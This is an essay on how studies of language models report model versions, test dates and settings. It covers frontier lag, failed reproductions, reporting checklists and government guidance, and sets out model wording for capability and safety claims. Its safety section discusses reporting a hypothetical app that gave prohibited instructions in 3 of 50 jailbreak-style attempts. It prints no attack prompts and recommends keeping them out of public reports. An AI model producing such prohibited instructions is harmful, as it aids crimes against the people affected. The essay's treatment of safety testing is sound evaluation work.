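The 180 days are roughly the usual delay between submission and publication. They leave out the time between testing and submission, so the assumed test date is probably too late for many papers, which makes the gap too large. This may partly explain why the gap is much smaller among papers with a stated date. Those papers could also differ in other ways. For example, researchers who record dates carefully may also tend to choose newer models.

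The guess about ChatGPT affects 1,897 papers. In 189 of them, the full text named the model that the abstract had left out. The guess was right in 70 of these cases and made the gap too large in the other 119. Assuming GPT-4o tends to make the gap too small, since 46 of 75 tests run after GPT-4o came out had used an older model. The 2.21 in the last row is an extreme case, calculated as if every researcher had the best subscription.

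The median was positive under every assumption, so it seems safe to say that the typical paper tested a model below the frontier. But I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of 10.45, because reasonable choices can cut it by more than half.

The evidence on tier lag is weaker. The median difference was 12.63 points among 4,014 papers, but it had to be positive because the analysis included only papers for which a stronger sibling model was available. The sibling also had to have come out within 90 days of the tested model, and in 2,588 of the papers the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to the release date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54. On a different capability index, from Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

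Gringras and Salahshoor also count "compound failures", papers with three faults at once: the tested model was at least 12 points behind the frontier, the paper didn't report or didn't use an important setting, and the abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general without a human comparison. By this definition, 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning failed. If either the general conclusion or the missing human comparison counts as the third fault, the rate rises to 36.8%. If the second fault requires failing on reasoning, tools and scaffolding together, only one paper in 9,434 remains. The rate therefore depends more on the chosen definition than on how common bad papers are.

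One illustration of how weaker settings could add up starts from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, which reduce it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The final figure is therefore an example of what could happen, not an estimate of how much performance researchers typically lose.

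### Can a language model do the counting?

Two people independently coded a sample of 450 papers to check DeepSeek's work. They agreed well on whether an abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but less well on which model was the main one (0.68). That was below the minimum of 0.80 set in advance, which should have halted the project until the problem was fixed. Gringras and Salahshoor continued because they had mistakenly calculated agreement on a different measure. They later used a mechanical rule that picks the highest-scoring model in each paper. Using the weakest listed model instead raises the median gap to 14.01, so the choice of main model doesn't create the gap.

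The search also missed roughly 40% of the relevant papers in the two broad topics that Gringras and Salahshoor checked, because some papers' visible text contains none of the search terms for language models. The models tested in the missed papers were slightly older, so including those papers probably wouldn't shrink the gap.

### Most of the ageing happens before submission

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications and found that the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old when the paper appeared. Journal delays accounted for only part of that age. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and review and production then took a median of 137 days.

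Of the articles published after the release of a successor to the model they tested, 80.6% were also submitted after that release, so faster peer review would help only somewhat. Preprints, which are posted without waiting for a journal, tested models with a median age of 218 days.

The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Part of the early rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT was only about a year old at the end of 2023. The sample also changed, with nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers coming from existing reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers from new searches. The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is less affected by the age of the field, and it shows no sign that papers are getting slower. Even so, 97% of the 2026 papers with an identifiable successor appeared after that successor's release, up from 69% in 2023, as new models arrived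 more often.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the same kind of delay in medicine. They took the newest model family named in each article's title or abstract and counted the quarters of a year from that family's latest release to the article's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in spring 2026. These averages include reviews and commentaries, which may not have tested anything.

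A model that gets no further releases grows one quarter older every quarter, so the delay would have increased even if researchers had changed nothing. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that, with the 2023 mix of models, the delay would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. The switch to newer models therefore offset

$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 56\%$$

of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred.

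Randomised trials named models that were 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies, after adjustment for publication date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. They note that 62% of trials used a model family with no recent releases, and that the 22 trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies.

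That second comparison can't answer the question. If a study named GPT-4, the calculation used the latest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out, even if the researchers had tested a much earlier one. A trial that took two years could therefore look almost as current as a preprint that took two weeks. Researchers starting a trial in 2023 might also have chosen GPT-3.5 because it was current, and OpenAI might have abandoned it before the results appeared. I suspect both the choice of model and the length of trials matter.

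### Conclusions about "AI"

A study of an old model misleads readers less if its abstract names the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead make a claim about AI or language models in general.

DeepSeek itself flagged only about 42% of the abstracts. Compared with the human coding, it caught roughly 76% of class-level claims and correctly cleared about 95% of the other abstracts. A standard correction for such errors gives

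$$\frac{0.42 - 0.05}{0.76 - 0.05} \approx 0.52$$

which is close to their more elaborate estimate. The human-coded sample also gave about 53%. There is still some judgement involved, since using only one coder's labels gives 50.2% and using only the other's gives 58.6%. "About half" seems a fair summary.

The odds that a paper makes such a claim are rising by about 23% a year. The way DeepSeek coded papers can't easily explain this, because the share also rose in the human-coded sample, from 42% of papers from 2022 to 2024 to 60% of those from 2025 and 2026.

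Some class-level claims will be justified, but the coding doesn't show how many. It doesn't distinguish a conclusion based on ten leading models from one based on a single small model, or a claim that AI can do something from a claim that it can't, which is harder to support. The 52.5% is the share of abstracts in which a reader can't see the limits of the claim.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions had used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an interval between 0.79 points closer and 0.20 points further away. This evidence gives no good reason to discount negative papers as more out of date than positive ones.

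They also caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Their measurements did not involve rerunning any tests. A finding that an older model gave dangerous medical advice may be correct, and it remains useful to a hospital that still uses that model. Finding out whether a newer model would do better requires a new test.

### Running the tests again

Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun published software engineering experiments. Of the 85 papers they examined, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 experiments could run. The team repeated each up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of the new results. None of the five reproduced completely. Most results held up in two studies and failed in the other three.

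The largest difference was in a study of translating programs between languages. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but it didn't name the snapshot. Angermeir and colleagues used gpt-4-0613 and got between 45.6% and 55.3%. They also had to rebuild the environment in which the translated programs ran, so the drop could come from the model, the environment or both.

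Another study found that a method of adding information to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 summarise code. With the snapshot used in the rerun, the method still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. A missing version can therefore affect conclusions about which method works, as well as the size of a score.

The count of failures needs careful interpretation because the reruns didn't always use the original model. One paper stated that it had used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but its code didn't specify this, and the team rerunning the study used a later snapshot. Most of the study's results fell outside the expected range, but that isn't evidence that they were wrong for the June version. Successful reproductions can also be uninformative. In one of the two studies whose results were mostly reproduced, a measure of precision ranged from 50% to 82% across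 30 runs with the same snapshot, so a wide range of published figures would have counted as reproduced.

Most papers never reached the comparison stage. Fifty of the 85 had missing or badly incomplete code or data, and others depended on unspecified versions of other software. The only major obstacle specific to commercial AI was that some models had been retired, which affected at least four of the 18 studies that had looked promising. Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that naming the exact snapshot made a study easier to reproduce, but five studies are far too few to show whether it helps. Naming the snapshot couldn't have helped with the experiments that used code-davinci-002, because OpenAI had already withdrawn that model.

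## Reporting standards and the wording of a capability claim

Researchers who leave out the test date or the reasoning setting could usually have supplied it, so a checklist can easily fix such omissions. Deciding what a report should contain is harder when the tester cannot find out which model answered. Little guidance exists for that case, partly because reporting standards for AI tests are new. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a fixed format for stating an audit's main claims next to their justifications, found that most existing regulations and governance frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

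### The VERSIO-AI checklist

*Frontier Lag* includes a proposed checklist, VERSIO-AI v1.2, for papers that test an existing language model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor opened a 60-day comment period with the September 2026 version, and they expect comments to change Items 5 and 12 in particular. The last column of the table below applies each item to a chat app that shows no model name.

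| Item | What the paper should give | Core item | For an app with no model name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model version, to the exact identifier the provider exposes | Yes | The tester can only state that the app showed none |
| 2 | Provider and access method | | Known |
| 3 | Dates of access or evaluation | | Known |
| 4 | The model's tier within its family, and why the researchers chose it | | Only the account's plan is known |
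| 5 | Declared capability frame (frontier, deployment or tier-specific), consistent with Item 1 | Yes | The tester can declare one, but nobody can check it against a model |
| 6 | Whether there was a comparator, its type and its version | | Known |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on, where applicable | Yes | Known only if the app shows it |
| 8 | Reasoning effort or thinking budget, where applicable | | Known only if the app shows it |
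| 9 | Tool use and retrieval | | Partly visible |
| 10 | Scaffolding, agent framework and multi-turn structure | | Only the turns are known |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | | Known, apart from the hidden system prompt |
| 12 | Sampling parameters and number of runs per item | | Only the number of runs is known |
| 13 | Agreement between conclusion and evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative finding | | Within the tester's control |

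Item 5 is about what the result represents. A paper that tested gpt-5.4-mini would fail this item if it presented the result as the state of frontier AI, but would pass if it presented the result as a test of a deployed model.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails any of the three core items, and estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. They acknowledge that they have not reconciled this rule with the one in their separate specification and journal template, which is based on Items 1 and 3 (version and date). For hosted models, the date seems too important to leave out of the minimum, because every tester knows it and readers can use it to look up what the provider was serving at the time. Reasoning status also belongs in the minimum, given how far GPT-5.4's WinoGrande score fell without reasoning.

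Either rule could cause trouble for studies of consumer apps. If an editor reads Item 1 strictly, a careful test of a free app that shows no model name fails automatically, even though a regulator may need that kind of app tested. The phrase "the provider exposes" allows a more lenient reading, in which "the app displayed no identifier" is a complete answer. The next version of the checklist should make this reading explicit.

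Item 1 may also be too easy to satisfy with an alias. One of the example identifiers in *Frontier Lag* is gpt-5.4-mini, which has no date. OpenAI also issues dated names, such as the gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 that the Stanford team used, so an undated name may well be an alias. A paper could report the alias exactly as the provider gives it, and readers still could not tell which snapshot produced the results.

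### Government guidance

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. International guidance from July still cited that draft. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that this part advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising.

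That advice applies whether or not the tester knows the version, but it doesn't settle how long a result stays valid. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group, faults the draft for lacking guidance on retesting after a model update. The criticism is fair when the test is of an alias or an app.

CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. NIST appears to have renamed the center since. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the center released another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February.

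The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government evaluators with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It completed its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July of that year, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on the US draft and covers how to choose and run automated tests. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no wording for a claim about an unidentified model.

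The guide usefully advises evaluators who adjust their prompts during a test to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also warns that a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. This warning is especially relevant to testers who report failures from a consumer app, because the app offers few settings to try besides the prompt.

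*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post written for the same network by Canada's federal industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators report at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limitations and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may not be better.

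ISED links to the CAISI template as an example of the kind it expects evaluators to use more, and adds that templates must stay flexible. The post doesn't explain how to report a version that nobody outside the company can learn, but it gives two reasons for describing the system in detail: others may want to replicate the test or see how it relates to their own use. They can't replicate a test of an unlabelled app, but a reader on the same free plan can still recognise their own situation from the product, plan and date.

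### Medicine and software engineering

MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. Ko and colleagues used it in their survey of medical journals. Its items include the model version, the date of the queries, the exact prompts, and whether the model had web access. A study can still report the last three when the version is uncertain, but many of the surveyed papers left them out.

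TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is much longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, and asks for the model's name and version. *Frontier Lag* describes it as a guideline for clinical prediction models and argues that neither it nor related guidelines apply to a simple test of a named model. That reading may be too narrow, since the full title of TRIPOD-LLM refers to "studies using large language models".

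The newest medical guideline is REFINE, an international consensus checklist published online on 26 February 2026 as *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026). Its first item covers the model's name, developer, version or identifier, release date and training cutoff. For each item, authors mark whether they reported it fully, partly or not at all, or whether it doesn't apply. Someone who tested an app that didn't show the exact model version could accurately mark the first item "partial" and explain what the app did show. A yes-or-no form wouldn't show whether the tester forgot to report the version or had no way to know it.

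*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering Involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) calls for studies to report the model's version and configuration, and recommends including an open model as a baseline. The baseline is especially valuable when the main subject is a closed product. If a tester gives the same 200 questions to a downloadable model and publishes its hash and settings, a later team can rerun that model to check that its questions and grading match the original. If the baseline score holds but the closed product's score has moved, the product has probably changed.

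### Five levels of knowledge

Whatever a tester knows about the model, the same records are worth keeping:

- the start and end time of each session, with the time zone
- the provider, the product and any other company that passed on the requests
- the account's plan and country, and whether it was new
- the model label on the screen, copied exactly and with a screenshot, or a note that there was none
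- the identifier in every API reply
- every visible setting, including reasoning effort, memory and personalisation
- which tools were on, and what they returned
- complete transcripts, including interrupted and failed attempts

The country matters because providers often release features in some places first, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health in the United States.

The following examples use an invented company, Lark, and an invented result of 140 of 200 geometry questions answered correctly. Only the tester's knowledge of the model changes from row to row.

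| What the tester has | A justified sentence | An unjustified sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | "Lark 3, run from weights with the published hash and settings, answered 140 of 200 questions correctly." | "Lark 3 cannot do better than 70%." |
| A dated snapshot through the API | "Lark's API, asked for lark-3-2026-10-14 on 4 December 2026 with high reasoning and no tools, answered 140 of 200 correctly." | "People who use Lark 3 in the app get the right answer 70% of the time." |
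| An alias | "On 4 December 2026, requests to the alias lark-3 produced 140 correct answers to 200 questions." | "lark-3 scores 70%." |
| An app with a model label | "The Lark app, on a Plus account with 'Lark 3 Thinking' selected, answered 140 of 200 correctly on 4 December 2026." | "lark-3-2026-10-14 scored 70%." |
| An app with no label | "The free Lark app, which showed no model name, answered 140 of 200 correctly on 4 December 2026." | "Lark 3 scored 70%." |

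A tester who holds the weights should also record the serving software, numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings. Others can then repeat the whole test, so a score reported this way has the strongest support. Even so, the score doesn't establish the most the model can do, because someone else may find a better prompt or scaffold.

Readers of a result from a dated snapshot have to trust the provider to keep the weights the same. A fallback model may have written some of the replies, so the tester needs the model identifier from each reply, not just from the start of the run. The sentence in the table names the API because the app may behave differently.

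The most common mistake when reporting an alias's score is to use the present tense. "lark-3 scores 70%" will sound true for as long as the name exists, but the evidence covers only the day of the test. If every reply lists lark-3-2026-10-14 as the model that answered, the report can give that name and make the same claim it would make for a snapshot. If the replies only repeat the alias, the tester should save the provider's changelog from the day of the test.

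An app's label may be a product name that covers several configurations. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* handles this well. Its table matches seven app labels to API identifiers. Two of the identifiers have dates and one is an alias, while Gemini's Fast and Thinking modes share an identifier but differ in thinking level. Wang and colleagues say they compare the app with "the closest documented API configuration", and they avoid attributing the gap to any one hidden component. Other reports can likewise put the app's label in quotation marks and describe the API name as a probable match.

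If an app doesn't show which model it runs, the report has to identify it by product, plan and date instead of a model name. The report can add the closest match from an identity test, but it shouldn't replace "the free Lark app" with that model's name. The app's own reply to "which model are you?" belongs only in the transcript.

If the provider sells API access, the tester can run the same questions through a dated snapshot on the same day, often at low cost, and report both scores. The API result won't identify the model behind the app, but it gives later readers one score they can trace to a named version.

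### Rewriting a report of 140 out of 200

Suppose the free Lark app answered 140 of 200 school geometry questions correctly, and a journalist gives the story this headline:

> AI gets 30% wrong

The arithmetic is right and almost everything else is missing. "AI" takes in every model in the world, "gets" suggests that the result is still true, and a reader can't tell what the questions were about. This version fixes all three:

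> Free Lark app got 30% of school geometry questions wrong in December test

Writing that the app got 70% right would be just as accurate. The choice between the two wordings is a matter of emphasis and doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the model version.

The article or paper then needs a sentence on the limitations, placed near the result:

> The app did not show which model answered, so this score applies to Lark's free service on 4 December 2026. A paid plan, another model or a later version could score higher or lower.

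A full abstract has room for the details that determine what the number means:

> We measured how often the free Lark app answers school geometry questions correctly. On 4 December 2026, we asked it 200 questions through one free account in Canada. We drew the questions at random from an unpublished pool of 5,000 and asked each one once, in random order, in a new chat with memory and web search off. The app displayed no model name, and we do not know which model or models answered. The app answered 140 questions correctly (70%; 95% confidence interval 63% to 76%). This estimates the share of the whole pool that the free app would have answered correctly that day. We did not test Lark's paid plans or any other company's service. We publish all transcripts and screenshots, and Lark had no part in the study.

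The random draw justifies both the interval and the sentence about the whole pool. If the researchers had picked 200 questions that looked interesting, they would have to drop that sentence and report only how the app did on those 200.

The discussion section could make one broader claim, that "at least one AI service available to the public could answer most questions like these", because the low end of the interval is above 50%. Claiming that "AI systems answer about 70% of such questions" would need tests of many systems, and even then the report should name the systems tested.

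If an article calls the 70% "a lower bound", readers need to know what it is a lower bound on, such as the ability of Lark's best public product. The phrase only confuses them if the article is about the advice that free users receive.

### Rewriting a report of 0 out of 20

Now suppose the same app fails all 20 problems from a harder set, at the level of an international olympiad. The faulty headline is easy to imagine:

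> AI can't solve olympiad geometry

Here the verb does as much damage as the subject. The tester saw an app fail, and "can't" turns those failures into a limit on every method and every model. A correct headline keeps to what happened:

> Free Lark app solved none of 20 olympiad geometry problems in December test

The limitations sentence has to be more specific than it was for the 70% score, because readers are more likely to take a zero as final:

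> These failures do not show that Lark's stronger models would fail, or that the same app would fail with a different prompt, more reasoning or several attempts.

The abstract could read as follows:

> We tested whether the free Lark app could solve olympiad geometry problems. On 4 December 2026, we gave it 20 problems, drawn at random from an unpublished set of 300, with one attempt each and the same short prompt. The app displayed no model name and offered no reasoning setting. It solved none of them. If the attempts were independent, its success rate on such problems under these conditions was probably below 14% (one-sided 95% limit). On the same day, we gave the same 20 problems to lark-3-2026-10-14 through Lark's API, with reasoning at its highest setting, and it solved 13. At least one of Lark's public models can therefore solve problems that the free app failed to solve.

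The comparison in the last two sentences is more useful than extra caveats. It shows that a stronger model did succeed, not just that one might have, and also that the problems were solvable and the grading could recognise a correct solution. If the API model had failed all 20 too, the report could extend its finding to one named snapshot at one setting. That still wouldn't support a claim that "AI can't" solve such problems, particularly now that GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

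A tester who can't run a comparison should at least report how many prompts they tried and how many attempts they made with each. A score of zero from ten attempts with each of five prompts is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than a zero from one attempt with one prompt.

### Safety findings

In a safety test, a harmful answer is usually the result that proves something. If the free Lark app gives someone working instructions for a crime, the service could produce those instructions on that day, whichever model wrote them. A report can make that claim without the version, and the provider can't reasonably dismiss it for omitting a model name that the app never showed.

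The sentence should include the number of attempts:

> On 4 December 2026, the free Lark app gave the prohibited instructions in 3 of 50 attempts with the same prompt.

The 6% result doesn't justify the claim "Lark 3 is unsafe", since another model may have answered and the API may have different filters. It also doesn't show that ordinary users get such answers 6% of the time, unless they write that prompt.

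A test that finds no harmful answers supports only a narrow claim, such as "The app gave no harmful answer to our 50 requests on 4 December". It doesn't support "Lark is safe". It also doesn't support "Lark 3 refuses such requests", because a filter in the app may have blocked them before any model replied. The result may not hold for the paid app, the API, next week's version, or even the same app when someone words the requests differently.

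Retests after an announced fix need particular care. Suppose Lark announces that it has repaired the problem, and 50 new attempts with the same prompt produce no harmful answer. The original 3 in 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 2%. At that rate, 50 attempts would produce no harmful answer about 36% of the time even without a fix. It would take roughly 150 clean attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. The report should therefore give the count and date of each test, and use the word "fixed" only when attributing it to the company.

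Testers also have to decide what to keep private. ISED recommends a general description for the public, more detail for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and full findings for the developer that has to fix the fault. A public safety report should leave out working jailbreak prompts. It should still state the product, plan, dates, number of attempts and visible label, because none of these helps anyone repeat the attack.

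The government guides are less useful here than for benchmarks. The network's guide excludes tests of safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

### When the provider won't identify the model

Researchers may object that outsiders can't meet these standards because they can't discover a consumer app's system prompt, routing rules or exact weights. They may also argue that a journal requiring these details would penalize testers for the company's secrecy.

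The objection is right about those items, and a good checklist should accept "not available to us" as an answer, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the rest. The surveys found that most papers omitted the test date, which researchers know without the provider's help. ISED also proposes that disclosure expectations be proportionate to the system's risk and potential impact, so a classroom exercise with a chatbot needn't meet the standard of a hospital trial.

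Some purposes still require the model to be identified. A hospital that plans to license a particular model for two years needs results for that model, and an honest description of a different service can't replace them. The hospital should test a dated snapshot, or have the provider confirm in writing which version was tested and promise notice of changes. Unlike most academics with free accounts, a buyer has the leverage to ask for this.

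If "not available" is an accepted answer, a tester could give it without looking for the model's name. An editor can mostly prevent this by asking for the screenshot or the raw API reply, either of which shows whether a name was there to copy.

### Whether the public can use a qualified claim

Journalists and policymakers may worry instead that a finding with so many conditions is useless. People want to know whether they can trust AI with their homework or their symptoms, and a finding about "one free account in Canada on 4 December" sounds evasive.

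Most of the conditions don't need to be in the headline. The plan, settings and interval can go in the abstract or the methods section, where specialists will look for them. The corrected headline about the 200 questions has 13 words and names the product that got them wrong, which is information readers can act on. "AI gets 30% wrong" is shorter, but a person who pays for a different company's model learns nothing from it about their own risk.

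Evidence sometimes supports a broad conclusion. If a team tests the strongest public models from eight companies with several prompts, and every model makes the same mistake, the team should write, "All eight leading models we tested in November made this mistake." This gives the public a general conclusion and states how many models it covers and when they were tested.

The objection has more force about what readers remember. Someone may read an exact headline and still tell a friend that "AI can't do geometry". *Frontier Lag* did not measure how readers interpret abstracts or track claims through later citations, so the harm from loose wording is plausible but unmeasured, and so is the benefit of VERSIO-AI. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. They note that a repeat audit could show whether reporting has improved, but that linking any improvement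 to the checklist would take a separate study.
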